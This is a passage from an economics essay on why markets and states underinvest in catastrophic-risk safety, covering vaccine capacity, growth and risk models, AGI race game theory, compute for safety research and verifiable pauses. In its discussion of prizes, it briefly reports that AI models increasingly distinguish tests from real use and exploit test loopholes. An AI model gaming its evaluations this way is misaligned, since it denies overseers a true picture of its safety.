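Standards and fines can reduce profits, and a strict enough rule could drive the provider out of the market or persuade agencies not to use the model. Subsidies avoid this but need public money. Tsoy suggests recovering part of the provider's subsidy by taxing the participants, since they would gain from the extra training but do not arrange to pay for it themselves. All these results assume perfect enforcement.

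Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, but the formula suggests why they would be different. An agency's investment depends on b, the amount the agency itself loses from accidents. With β still at 1, an agency that bore only 1 percent of the harm would aim for a tenth as much safety, and one that bore 0.01 percent would aim for a hundredth as much. Competition makes companies careful about accidents that would lose them customers, but it does little to prevent harm to people who would never have bought from them.

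### What a vaccine factory is worth

In January 2021, COVID was killing about 300,000 people and cutting world GDP by about $500 billion each month, according to *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021, as summarised by Healthcare Economist). Alex Tabarrok's *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (Marginal Revolution, 2021) values that year's capacity to make 3 billion vaccine courses at about $17.4 trillion, or $5,800 a course. The American government's first contract with Pfizer paid $39 for a two-dose course, less than 1 percent of that value.

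Even if companies could charge more for each course of vaccine, they would have little reason to build large factories. Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, sum up the social value of a bigger factory as "capacity equals speed". Suppose 3 billion people want a vaccine. Factories that make 2 billion courses a year would take 18 months to supply them, and factories that make 3 billion would take 12. The companies sell 3 billion courses either way, so larger factories bring in the same money a little sooner.

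For everybody else, the larger factories cut the average wait from nine months to six. If the damage falls in proportion to the share of people still waiting, this saves the equivalent of three months of pandemic, or about 900,000 lives and $1.5 trillion of GDP. Marginal Revolution gives a similar figure, $2.4 trillion, for the value of advance purchase commitments if they raised capacity from 2 to 3 billion courses. Tabarrok guessed that governments had spent about $20 billion on vaccines in total.

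These estimates come from economists, including Tabarrok, who had urged governments to buy more capacity. But the estimated value of a course is about 150 times its price, so the conclusion would hold even if the estimates were several times too high. A later review, *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics* (Athey, Castillo and colleagues, 2022), finds that drug companies are unlikely to have a private incentive to build capacity at the best scale and speed for society.

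The incentive is even weaker before a pandemic starts. Suppose another pandemic as bad as COVID has a 1 percent chance of arriving each year, and standby factories for an extra billion courses would again be worth $2.4 trillion. Keeping them ready would then be worth an average of $24 billion a year to the world, but at $39 a course, their owner could expect at most $390 million a year. If the factories cost $5 billion a year to maintain, no company would keep them ready without public money, even though the benefit to the world would be nearly five times the cost.

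Vaccines are also easier to sell than most safeguards, because each person who gets one benefits directly and governments were desperate to buy them. A company that slightly reduces the risk of extinction has no such customers.

### The case for going faster

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that slowing technology down, even if markets favour capability, could easily backfire. They find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may well be high, and that below this rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer.

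Their argument starts from the fact that dangerous technology already exists. If the world faces a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction and stays at that stage for 50 years, the total risk is about 5 percent. If it gets through the stage in 25 years, the total is about 2.5 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in an earlier draft with the same title, write h(Z) for the hazard rate at each level of overall technology Z and add up the risk over levels instead of years:

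total hazard = ∫ h(Z) × (dt/dZ) dZ

Here dt/dZ is the time spent at each level of technology, and the chance of survival is e raised to minus the total hazard. Faster progress reduces the time spent at every level, which improves the chance of survival if later technology becomes safe enough. If it never does, the total hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any speed. Staying at one level forever is the worst policy, because even a small hazard would eventually kill everyone.

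Their second reason is that richer people will pay more for safety. In the full model, society consumes a share x of what it could produce and gives up the rest for safety, so consumption is C = Zx. The hazard rate is

h = k × Z^a × x^b, with b > a > 0 and b > 1

Better technology raises the hazard, and spending on safety lowers it. Replacing x with C/Z gives h = k × Z^(a−b) × C^b. The model assumes that b is greater than a, which is a strong assumption about the world. Under it, a society that keeps its living standards fixed and puts all further growth into safety will see the risk fall. If the assumption is false, catastrophe in this model is unavoidable unless consumption falls towards zero.

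A planner then chooses x to maximise society's wellbeing over time. Even a planner who discounts the future heavily can eventually spend a lot on safety, provided that the benefit of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer. The planner accepts rising risk while people are poor, then spends more on safety later, and the risk falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve.

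In their simulation, the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has about a 65 percent chance of surviving in the long run. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

In the same simulation, the planner spends nothing on safety until the risk peaks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit this is potentially unappealing and say a small change to the hazard formula would remove it. Jones's baseline has about the same yearly risk, but the best policy there is to spend nearly a sixth of GDP on safety immediately. The two models differ mainly in how much the first dollars spent on safety reduce the risk.

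Harris reports that Thorstad's objection about consumption was aimed at Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the model. The newer model avoids this objection by making technology itself the source of the danger.

The benefit of speed is less clear if the danger comes from inventing technologies rather than from having them. If each new experiment carries a fixed chance of disaster, doing the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk, and only stopping would lower it. If experiments are more dangerous when many happen at once, speed adds to the risk. The 2025 version, in a passage quoted by the business newsletter 2PM in *Strategy* (2026), accepts this but concludes that the safest growth rate is above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk.

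### When nobody plans well

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that a planner weighs the costs and benefits of safety for society as a whole. Real companies and governments do not, which is why the gap between private and social returns is a problem.

They give an example of what can go wrong. Suppose safety improves on a fixed schedule that takes no account of new technology, so the hazard rate is

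h = Z/(1 + t)², with Z = (1 + t)^k

If k is 0.5, the total hazard over all time is 2, and humanity has a 14 percent chance of surviving. If faster progress raises k to 1.5, technology advances faster than the safeguards, the total hazard becomes infinite, and the chance of survival drops to zero.

They conclude that slowing technology down lowers total risk only if policy fails badly enough, for long enough, to outweigh the benefits of growth. They also cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that actual policy is far from optimal. Jones's figures support this, at least for AI. If the policy failure is temporary, growth could still lower total risk in the long run, but people who expect dangerous AI within a few years cannot count on voters getting rich enough in time to demand protection.

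The result also applies only to growth that speeds up every technology equally. Leigh objects that markets speed up A more than D, and this model does not show that such uneven growth is safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may do more good than speeding up or slowing down all research. They also say they are not arguing against regulation, since one of the main benefits of growth in their model is that it brings strict regulation sooner.

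Shulman raised a different doubt on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium in 2012, arguing that growing wealth should eventually lead societies to deal with natural risks such as asteroids. As the world gets richer, an impact would destroy more, while better technology makes it cheaper to find and deflect asteroids. If the potential damage keeps growing and the cost of a telescope to find them stays the same, even people who care only about themselves will sooner or later want to buy one.

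For man-made risks, the cost of control may rise as fast as GDP or faster. Holding back a dangerous technology means giving up some of what it produces, and that loss grows as the technology becomes more valuable. Delaying AI by a year would have cost very little in 2010 but would cost a great deal now. Arms control also gets harder when each country has more wealth to defend. If Shulman is right, b may not be greater than a for these risks, and people could get richer without getting safer. The problem is smaller for vaccines, better sensors and other measures that don't restrict technology.

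### Paying for defence

The simplest remedy is for governments to fund defence through research grants. A grant need not cover the whole cost. In the example at the start, $70 million of public money would be enough for the company to break even on a safeguard worth $1 billion. But officials have to guess how much a company needs, and companies will ask for grants for work they would have done anyway. Grants also pay for effort whether or not it succeeds, and in biology or AI the results may strengthen dangerous capabilities as well as defences.

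In an advance purchase commitment, a government promises to buy a set quantity of a product at a set price if somebody makes one that works. This suits vaccines, protective masks and rapid tests, because the buyer can describe the product in a contract and check it on delivery. But a promise to pay only per course of vaccine would not lead a manufacturer to build a large enough factory, because a small one would eventually sell the same number of courses. The buyer has to pay for the capacity itself or pay more for early deliveries.

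Prizes also pay for results, and the government doesn't need to know in advance who is likely to succeed, but it can be difficult to judge the winner. A cheaper sensor for airborne viruses is easy to test, but a method for making advanced AI safe is hard to test because, according to Bengio and colleagues, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A large prize for passing a safety test could mostly reward systems that are good at passing tests. For the hardest problems in AI safety, grants are probably better, despite their waste.

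A more drastic option is to fund defence before capability. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable models and research on safety. At full speed, the laboratory uses half its computing power for capability research and 5 percent for safety research. It reaches AI that outperforms top human experts after 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of losing control of it. Gan took that probability, which is a judgement rather than a measurement, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

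Under the alternative, the laboratory spends the first months entirely on safety research and then follows the same development path. Computing power quadruples every year in the model, so a laboratory that starts a year late can repeat the original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. If it also puts the rest into safety, the risk drops to 8 percent. Customers get no service for two years and lose 13 percent of the service's value over five years. If safety research works as well as the scenario assumes, a shorter version with 7.5 months of safety work reduces the five-year value by only 4.1 percent and still keeps the monthly risk under a fixed limit of about 1 percent.

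The outcome depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. In the scenario, putting all computing power into it halves the danger every 2.9 months. If the research is less than 57 percent as productive as that, no policy can keep the monthly risk under the limit without delaying development by more than a year.

Even the good outcome leaves an 8 percent chance of disaster, so the policy is attractive mostly because the starting point is so bad. No company would voluntarily give up two years of sales for a benefit that goes mainly to other people. A government would have to require it or pay for it, and the company would still want to know what its competitors were doing in the meantime.

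## Races between firms and between states

A company that gives up two years of sales for safety may lose its customers to a rival that then causes the catastrophe anyway. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, can show when fear of this is enough to keep a company racing.

Suppose two firms can each join a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do. The winner gets a prize worth $60 billion, and if both firms race, each has an even chance of winning. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if one firm races and 12 percent if both do. A catastrophe costs each firm $300 billion, whether or not it raced. The table gives the average results in billions of dollars, with firm 1's result first.

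| | Firm 2 stays out | Firm 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 stays out | 0 and 0 | −30 and 30 |
| Firm 1 races | 30 and −30 | −6 and −6 |

If firm 2 races, firm 1 loses $30 billion on average by staying out and only $6 billion by joining in. Staying out lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, which is worth $6 billion to firm 1, but it also means giving up a half-chance at the prize, and that chance is worth $30 billion. If firm 2 stays out, firm 1 can make $30 billion by racing alone. Each firm therefore races whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if neither had raced. This is the prisoners' dilemma again, and the table doesn't include the harm a catastrophe would do to everybody else.

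If a catastrophe instead cost each firm $1 trillion, a firm racing alone would lose $40 billion on average, so it would stay out if it trusted its rival to do the same. But if the rival raced, the firm would join, because it would lose an average of $90 billion by racing and $100 billion by staying out. This is a *coordination game*: both firms racing and both staying out are stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Above $1.5 trillion, the extra 2 percentage points of risk cost a firm more than its half-chance at the prize is worth, so neither firm races.

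Economists who model AI races disagree mainly about which of these three cases is closest to the truth.

### More firms, more speed

In 2016, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published an early model of teams that give up safety for speed. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) explain that the danger in that model depends on the teams' abilities, their hostility towards each other and what they know. The 2016 model leaves out why teams invest in the race at all.

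*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of doom but delays AGI's arrival.

A simple contest shows why extra firms push this choice towards speed. Suppose a firm's chance of winning equals its share of everything the industry spends on speed. If n equal firms spend S in total, one more unit raises a firm's chance by

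(1 − 1/n)/S

A firm with no rivals gains nothing from the extra unit, because it will win anyway. With two firms the gain is 0.5/S, and with ten it is 0.9/S. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

The model also has a critical market size. Each firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI if there are fewer firms than this, but if there are more, the expected value is negative and they race anyway.

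The opening example works in a similar way. One firm alone expects to make $30 billion, but two expect to lose $6 billion each. If each further racer adds another 2 percentage points of risk, a third firm expects to lose $36 billion by staying out and $22 billion by joining, so it joins. Firms keep joining until nine are racing and the chance of catastrophe is 26 percent. In an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda says firms would still race "because other firms are racing". This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology in public while spending billions to develop it.

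In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When there are few firms, more resources can lower the risk of doom, because firms can spend them on safety as well as speed. Above a critical number of firms, more resources raise the risk. A tax on computing power could therefore make a crowded industry safer and a concentrated one more dangerous. A regulator would need to know whether the industry is above the critical number, which nobody has measured.

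These firms are all rational, but people in laboratory races may be more reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose unsafe development even when the risk, which fell only on the player who took it, could reach 90 percent. Players who accept such odds for themselves seem unlikely to be more careful when others share the loss, though a company's board has more to lose and more time to think.

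### When a worse catastrophe does not deter anyone

A large enough loss ends the race in the opening example, but Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that it would not end a real race to AGI.

Two players are deciding whether to deploy AGI first. Let V be the value of AGI, S the share of that value that goes to the follower, and π the probability that the AGI is safe. An unsafe AGI costs each player D, and the leader has also invested I. Their average payoffs are:

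Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever

V > I/((1 − 2S)π)

Suppose the investment is $100 billion, the AGI has a 90 percent chance of being safe, the winner takes everything and a catastrophe costs each player $10 trillion. Leading is better than following once AGI is worth about $111 billion. But if we count the leader's own expected loss from a catastrophe, deploying is profitable only if AGI is worth more than $1.22 trillion. Between these two values, which Tan calls the "suicide region", a player deploys despite expecting to lose money. If the catastrophe costs each player $100 trillion, the bottom of the range stays at $111 billion and the top rises to about $11.2 trillion.

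This result depends on the assumption that the danger is the same whoever deploys. Holding back then makes nobody safer, because the rival deploys an equally risky system at the same moment. If holding back gave researchers a little more time, the size of the loss would again affect the player's choice. Suppose the delay raised the chance of a safe AGI by half a percentage point. With $100 trillion at stake, waiting would save the player $500 billion on average, and leading would pay only if AGI were worth more than $667 billion. That threshold would be higher for a worse catastrophe.

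Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race has already started and each side assumes the other will speed up. That is plausible for the last weeks before deployment, but less so for the years before, when a leading developer that slows down gives its rivals less to copy and less reason to hurry.

A player's confidence in its own caution strengthens its incentive to race. If it thinks its AGI is half a percentage point more likely to be safe than its rival's, and $100 trillion is at stake, being first is worth an extra $500 billion to it. It would then deploy first even if the AGI were otherwise worth nothing. Both players can believe that they are the safer one. Tan reads public statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI as examples of this reasoning.

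Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, drop the assumption and get a different answer. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady pace. The risk depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety research, so a pause by the leader makes everyone safer. When the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium (a set of choices that no firm wants to change on its own). At intermediate levels, the firms may race or hold back together, and when the hazard is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. These are the three cases from the opening example. Faster safety research and more patient firms both make restraint easier to sustain.

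Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide a new system for months before releasing it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race has a limit. If they find out slowly enough, racing until disaster strikes can become an equilibrium, because each firm would rather stop second. The same can happen if each firm suspects that its rival would never stop, and if that suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

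Tan offers two ways to change the payoffs. The first is a penalty that does not cancel out because only the leader pays it. To make the leader as cautious as the two players together would want, the penalty for an unsafe AGI has to be 2D, or $20 trillion in the example. Nobody has that much money, and a court could not collect it after extinction, so the company would have to hand over the money before deployment and would forfeit it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate.

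The formula overstates the deposit needed for that scheme, because it assumes a company pays the penalty only if its AGI turns out to be unsafe. Under the scheme, a company that deploys without a certificate is certain to lose its deposit. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, a $2 trillion deposit would therefore deter the company as much as a $20 trillion penalty that applied only if the AGI was unsafe. That is still enormous, but closer to what the largest companies are worth.

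The second remedy is to share the prize. In the example, the follower would have to receive about 48 percent of AGI's value before the leader waited as long as would be best for the two players combined. At 50 percent, neither player has any reason to be first. A windfall clause, an agreement to give away part of any enormous profits, could in principle share the prize this way. But if the winner is as dominant as in the model, the loser may have no way to force the winner to pay.

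### Rivalry between states

For governments, the prize includes military power. Abraham and colleagues model two countries that can each develop AGI at a normal pace or speed up by neglecting safety. The first country to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. A country that stays at the normal pace while its rival speeds up still has a chance x of being first, which is below one half. If either country speeds up, both pay a cost c for the added danger. Speeding up is then the better choice whatever the rival does if

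(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If a country can expect to gain more than it loses by speeding up against a cautious rival, the countries are in a prisoners' dilemma. Otherwise, they are in a coordination game, and caution on both sides is stable.

The value of a statistical life gives a rough idea of which case applies to the United States. On Jones's figures, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, or $33 trillion for 330 million Americans. If speeding up adds one percentage point of extinction risk, and x is 0.2, it is justified only if coming first is worth $110 trillion more than coming second, or about three and a half years of American GDP. A government that took its own safety rules seriously would therefore probably be in a coordination game with China, and would hold back if it could be sure that China would too.

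Officials may not see it that way, because they might put the added risk at a tenth of a point or think that the loser of the race would lose its independence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that they could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind. It adds that a race would probably reduce the time for alignment research and increase secrecy about the results, and would make it harder for the United States and China to work together on safety.

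In this model, it is also stable for both countries to speed up, however large c is, because the second country to do so adds no danger. Tan makes a similar assumption. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two reckless countries were more dangerous than one.

Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI seems far away. In a version of the model with many rounds, each country can threaten to speed up permanently if the other ever does. Suppose the expected gain from speeding up is 24 and the cost is 10. Ordinary AI progress earns each country 5 a round if both are cautious and 3 if both speed up, while a country that speeds up alone earns 6. The threat then keeps both countries cautious as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any round is below about 45 percent. Above that, the future income a country would lose by speeding up first is worth too little to deter it.

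A government has more reason than a firm to fear a catastrophe, because it answers for its citizens' lives as well as for profits. But a race between states is harder to restrain, because nobody can force the United States and China to follow the same rule, as the American government can with two American companies. Bengio and colleagues observe that countries may be reluctant to adopt safety measures that slow their own development if they think others are not adopting them.

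Nuclear deterrence is a poor model for a race to AGI. In a nuclear standoff, a country that doesn't strike first survives as long as both sides can strike back, so more destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive. In a race to AGI, a country that waits could still be destroyed by its rival's mistake, or lose the race if its rival succeeds.

The United States and China may also be competing for somewhat different things. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that American efforts may concentrate on building the most advanced AI systems and Chinese efforts on deploying AI widely. If so, China may lose less by coming second than it does in the model, and it would give up less by agreeing to hold back the most advanced systems. The United States would give up more than China under such an agreement, which could make the terms harder to settle.

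### What happened in 2026

In January, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so," as quoted by Fudenberg and Koh. Amodei agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

By September, Amodei was publicly calling on the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon supported him. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI down.

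Executives' statements that they would pause if everybody else did are consistent with a race, but they don't show whether the companies are in a coordination game or a prisoners' dilemma. In a coordination game, each firm wants to stop if the others do. Firms in a prisoners' dilemma would cheat on a voluntary rule, but they also want one that binds everyone. An executive in either situation has little to lose by saying he would pause if the others did.

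Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the existing companies and their profits. This would be regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the firms it regulates. The race models do not refute this objection. Bueno de Mesquita, in the Harris School of Public Policy article, says that calls for industry-wide rules need not be public-spirited, since common limits also free companies from the pressure to cut corners. A rule can therefore both make the world safer and make the leading companies richer. We would learn more from a rule's details than from its supporters' motives. A limit on how fast the leading companies may advance burdens them, while an expensive licence mostly keeps out newcomers.

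On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reports that each company promised to put controls on its models, have an internal team check them, and bring in an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit the speed of AI development. Companies caught in a race could be expected to sign such an agreement, since they can promise to be more careful without giving up a lead.

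Companies also had a financial incentive to move quickly. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations in the trillions, which they would have to justify with better and better models. President Trump also described AI as a contest, writing, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!"

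Some behaviour fits these models less well. The firms in the opening example would never pay for a safeguard that protected only strangers, yet several real companies added safeguards against biological weapons to their AI models in 2025. Bengio and colleagues caution that evidence is limited on how well such voluntary measures work over time. The accord's outside audits would be another modest example, if the companies carry them out.

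One likely reason for the mismatch is that the models treat a company as a single person who wants money. Real companies employ people who could die in the catastrophe and who may refuse to help cause it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told Mills that people inside the AI companies continually debate whether they should stop. The models leave out such doubts, so they may exaggerate how hard companies race. But the most worried employees may be the first to leave, which would weaken their influence.

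### Fewer firms or a common rule

Gan estimates the effects of several remedies by adding rivals to the earlier scenario of a single laboratory. At full speed, that laboratory reached expert-level AI in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. In the new scenario, laboratories compete for a commercial prize, and each decides what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable.

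Delay helps in this scenario because safety research continues in the meantime. A racing laboratory accepts one more month of delay only if that month lowers the total hazard by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × q

N is the number of laboratories and r is the monthly discount rate. The strength of the contest, κ, measures how much a month's head start improves a laboratory's odds of winning, and q is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three laboratories, the formula gives about 8.3 percent. If a common rule set the same pace for everybody, the laboratories together would accept the extra month for a cut of 0.25 percent. Most of the difference, 7.5 points, comes from the contest for the prize. Another half point arises because each laboratory ignores the harm its speed does to the other two.

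| Who sets the pace | Computing power spent on capability | Months to reach expert-level AI | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories, racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three laboratories, racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five laboratories, racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Common rule, delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that three laboratories would race at exactly the speed the scenario assumed, so the model is not evidence of how hard real laboratories race. It also assumes that a year of ordinary safety research removes almost two thirds of all later hazard. If safety research did not reduce later hazard, laboratories would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. If full speed carried a 25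 percent risk instead of 75 percent, the common rule would lower the risk to about 4 percent.

Merging three laboratories into two lowers the risk by 22 points, but merging five into three lowers it by only 6. Mergers also leave customers with less choice and concentrate power among fewer people. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation makes society better off in some circumstances, and Dziuda suggests combining a limit on the number of competitors with public support for those that remain. A merger of American companies would not remove a Chinese competitor.

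The common rule works far better in the model, but most of its benefit depends on the laboratories accepting very long delays. With no limit on delay, they almost stop capability research and take nearly six years to make the progress they would make in 18 months of racing. If they can delay by only one year, the chance of catastrophe is still 47 percent. Companies that agreed on a pace among themselves could also break competition law, and the plan for the accord's signatories to meet regularly has already raised that concern.

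One careful company cannot replace a common rule. In Gan's scenario, if one of the three laboratories slows to the pace the rule would set, the others cut their capability research from 50 to 35 percent of computing power, and the risk falls only to 57 percent. One laboratory's restraint is more likely to slow the others when there are few rivals. If N laboratories are moving at nearly the same speed, the others slow down in response only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the rest of a laboratory's business. This condition always holds with two laboratories, but with four the prize must be worth more than eight times the rest of the business.

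A stranger result is that laboratories would slow down voluntarily if they published all their capability research immediately, because none could get ahead by hurrying. In practice, companies would probably withhold their best ideas for a few months, and foreign rivals would read the rest.

### A cautious public project

A government could also enter the race with its own project that puts safety first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this can help in some circumstances, because private companies respond to a careful competitor by becoming more careful.

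This is consistent with their finding that more competitors make a race more dangerous, because the public project does not put winning ahead of safety. It would have to be good enough for companies to take seriously and stay cautious even when it fell behind. That could be difficult for a government that had promised voters it would beat China. Other countries might also see a large state laboratory as proof that the race had become military.

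### Moving computing power to safety

Another option is to do more safety research without changing the pace of the race. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines shifting computing power from customers to safety research. Customers would give up services worth about two months of normal use over the 18 months. Safety research's share of computing power would roughly triple, from 5 percent to about 15, if the share stayed constant. Doing more of the research early would reduce the risk further, since early discoveries protect against every later danger. The best timing lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger is smaller to begin with.

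Under this policy every new capability arrives on schedule, so no laboratory falls behind its rivals, and companies should find it easier to accept than a pause. Gan also tested rules that slow capability research as well. If customers can give up no more than those two months of services, this policy comes within one point of the best of those rules.

Taking the extra computing power from customers does not always cause the smallest loss. Customers benefit from finishing sooner if they can then use the computers that capability research no longer needs. If they can't, a delay does them little harm, and capability research should give up some of its share too. Gan interprets Anthropic's 2026 accounts as a case where taking computing power from capability research would cause a smaller loss. In one week of that year, the company put about 6 percent of its research computing power into safety.

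Safety rules reduce risk less if laboratories remain free to choose their speed. In the racing model, requiring laboratories to put 25 percent of their computing power into safety lowers the risk only from 75 to about 54 percent, because they use the extra safety to race harder and put all their remaining computing power into capability. If a common rule also governs their speed, the same safety share lowers the risk to about 4 percent. A regulator would also have to distinguish safety research from capability research, even though some work is both.

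### An agreement that has to outlast the computers

Rules that bind only one country leave foreign developers free to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower needs about a year to catch up, because most of its early progress comes from copying and there is less to copy as the gap closes. In this model, some domestic safety rules raise the world's risk. A monthly limit on danger makes the leader's research safer but slows the leader late in the race, when the follower can match it with a very capable system of its own.

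An agreement that both countries can check avoids this, but it gets harder to maintain over time. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a follower that cheats after two years can catch up with the frozen frontier in less than 6 months, compared with 12 months if it cheats on the first day. In the example, the agreement is worth the cost of inspections only while each country would have at least about seven months to respond to cheating, which is the case until month 19 of the pause.

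The agreement can last almost 32 months if inspections cost half as much, but it fails from the start if they cost twice as much. At the original cost, joint commitments to safety research extend it to about 25 months. These durations depend on invented values for what each country has at stake, and the model leaves out the risk that inspectors might see military secrets, which some scholars think is the main reason arms control is rare. Still, the results suggest that cheap, reliable ways to monitor computer chips would be worth developing before any pause begins. The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause for five years from 2035, nearly twice as long as the agreement lasts in this example with the cheaper inspections.

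## How the failures combine, and which matters most

A treaty between the United States and China could slow a race, but somebody would still have to pay for safer laboratories, vaccines and safety research. Free-riding and the absence of future generations both discourage people from paying, though to very different degrees. We can compare them by working out what one dollar spent on mitigation is worth to larger and larger groups of people.

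### What one dollar is worth, and to whom

The measures that Shulman and Thornley list in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* would cost up to $400 billion and cut the chance of a global catastrophe over a decade by 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the value of one dollar to a group of N people is

N × 0.001 × 5/9 × VSL / $400 billion

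With a VSL of $7 million, the whole list is worth about $3,900 to one American, who would get back about a millionth of a cent in safety for each dollar donated. Even a billionaire willing to pay a thousand times as much to survive would get back only a thousandth of a cent per dollar.

The same dollar is worth about $3.20 to all 330 million Americans together. Discounting at 7 percent for ten years cuts this to $1.60, the return in the original American calculation.

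The world figure depends on how we value foreigners' lives. People in poorer countries can't afford to pay as much for safety, so their VSL is lower. If VSL is proportional to income, a dollar spent on preventing extinction is worth about four times as much to the world as to Americans. But income is a poor guide to how much someone's life matters, so the table's last row values every life at $7 million.

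| Whose benefit counts | Value of one dollar | After discounting |
|---|---|---|
| One American | $0.00000001 | $0.000000005 |
| A country with a thousandth of the world's income | $0.013 | $0.0065 |
| All Americans | $3.20 | $1.60 |
| Everyone, with VSL in proportion to income | $13 | $6.50 |
| Everyone, with VSL at $7 million | $78 | $39 |

These figures rest on several assumptions:

- The list lowers the risk by 0.1 points, which is a judgement.
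- Every dollar on the list does the same amount of good, whoever spends it.
- A catastrophe kills exactly five people in nine, and people in every country are equally likely to die.
- Governments pay the whole cost now, and the whole benefit arrives in ten years.
- Preventing smaller disasters is worth nothing.
- A death from plague or nuclear winter is no worse than a death on the road.

The last two assumptions probably make the figures too low. American and British officials have recommended a higher VSL for cancer than for accidents because cancer is a worse way to die, and Shulman and Thornley think the same applies to catastrophes. Ord pointed out that the second assumption makes the figures too high for the last dollar spent.

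### How large is each gap?

The return to the nation is 330 million times the return to one person. Taxation exists to close this gap. If the government makes everyone contribute equally, each American pays about $1,200 for the list and gets safety worth about $2,000 after discounting.

Counting benefits to the whole world, instead of only to a country's own citizens, multiplies the return by four for the United States and by a thousand for the small country in the table. Free-riding can fully explain why the small country does not fund the list, because each dollar it spends returns less than a cent to its citizens. But the United States does not fund the list either, and free-riding cannot explain that, because each dollar it spends would return more than a dollar to Americans.

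The effect of counting later generations is harder to measure. In the standard calculation, Americans alive today receive 80 percent of the life-years, worth about $1.29 per dollar spent. Adding children born before the catastrophe raises the return to $1.60, a factor of only 1.25, but the calculation leaves out everyone who would have been born after the catastrophe.

A simple model gives an idea of what those people add. Suppose the catastrophe would kill everyone, the population would otherwise stay constant, and everyone would live to exactly 80. If we discount later life-years at a yearly rate of ρ, the value of all future life-years divided by the value of those belonging to people already alive is

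(1/ρ) ÷ [1/ρ − (1 − e^(−80ρ))/(80ρ²)]

| Yearly discount on life-years | Factor from counting later generations |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3 |
| 3% | 1.6 |
| 1% | 3.2 |
| 0.18% | 15 |
| 0.1% | 26 |

The 0.18 percent row is for someone who discounts future lives only because humanity might die out anyway, and who expects Ord's risk of 1 in 6 per century to last forever. Even for this person, counting later generations multiplies the return by about 15, less than the factor of 24 from valuing foreigners' lives equally with Americans'.

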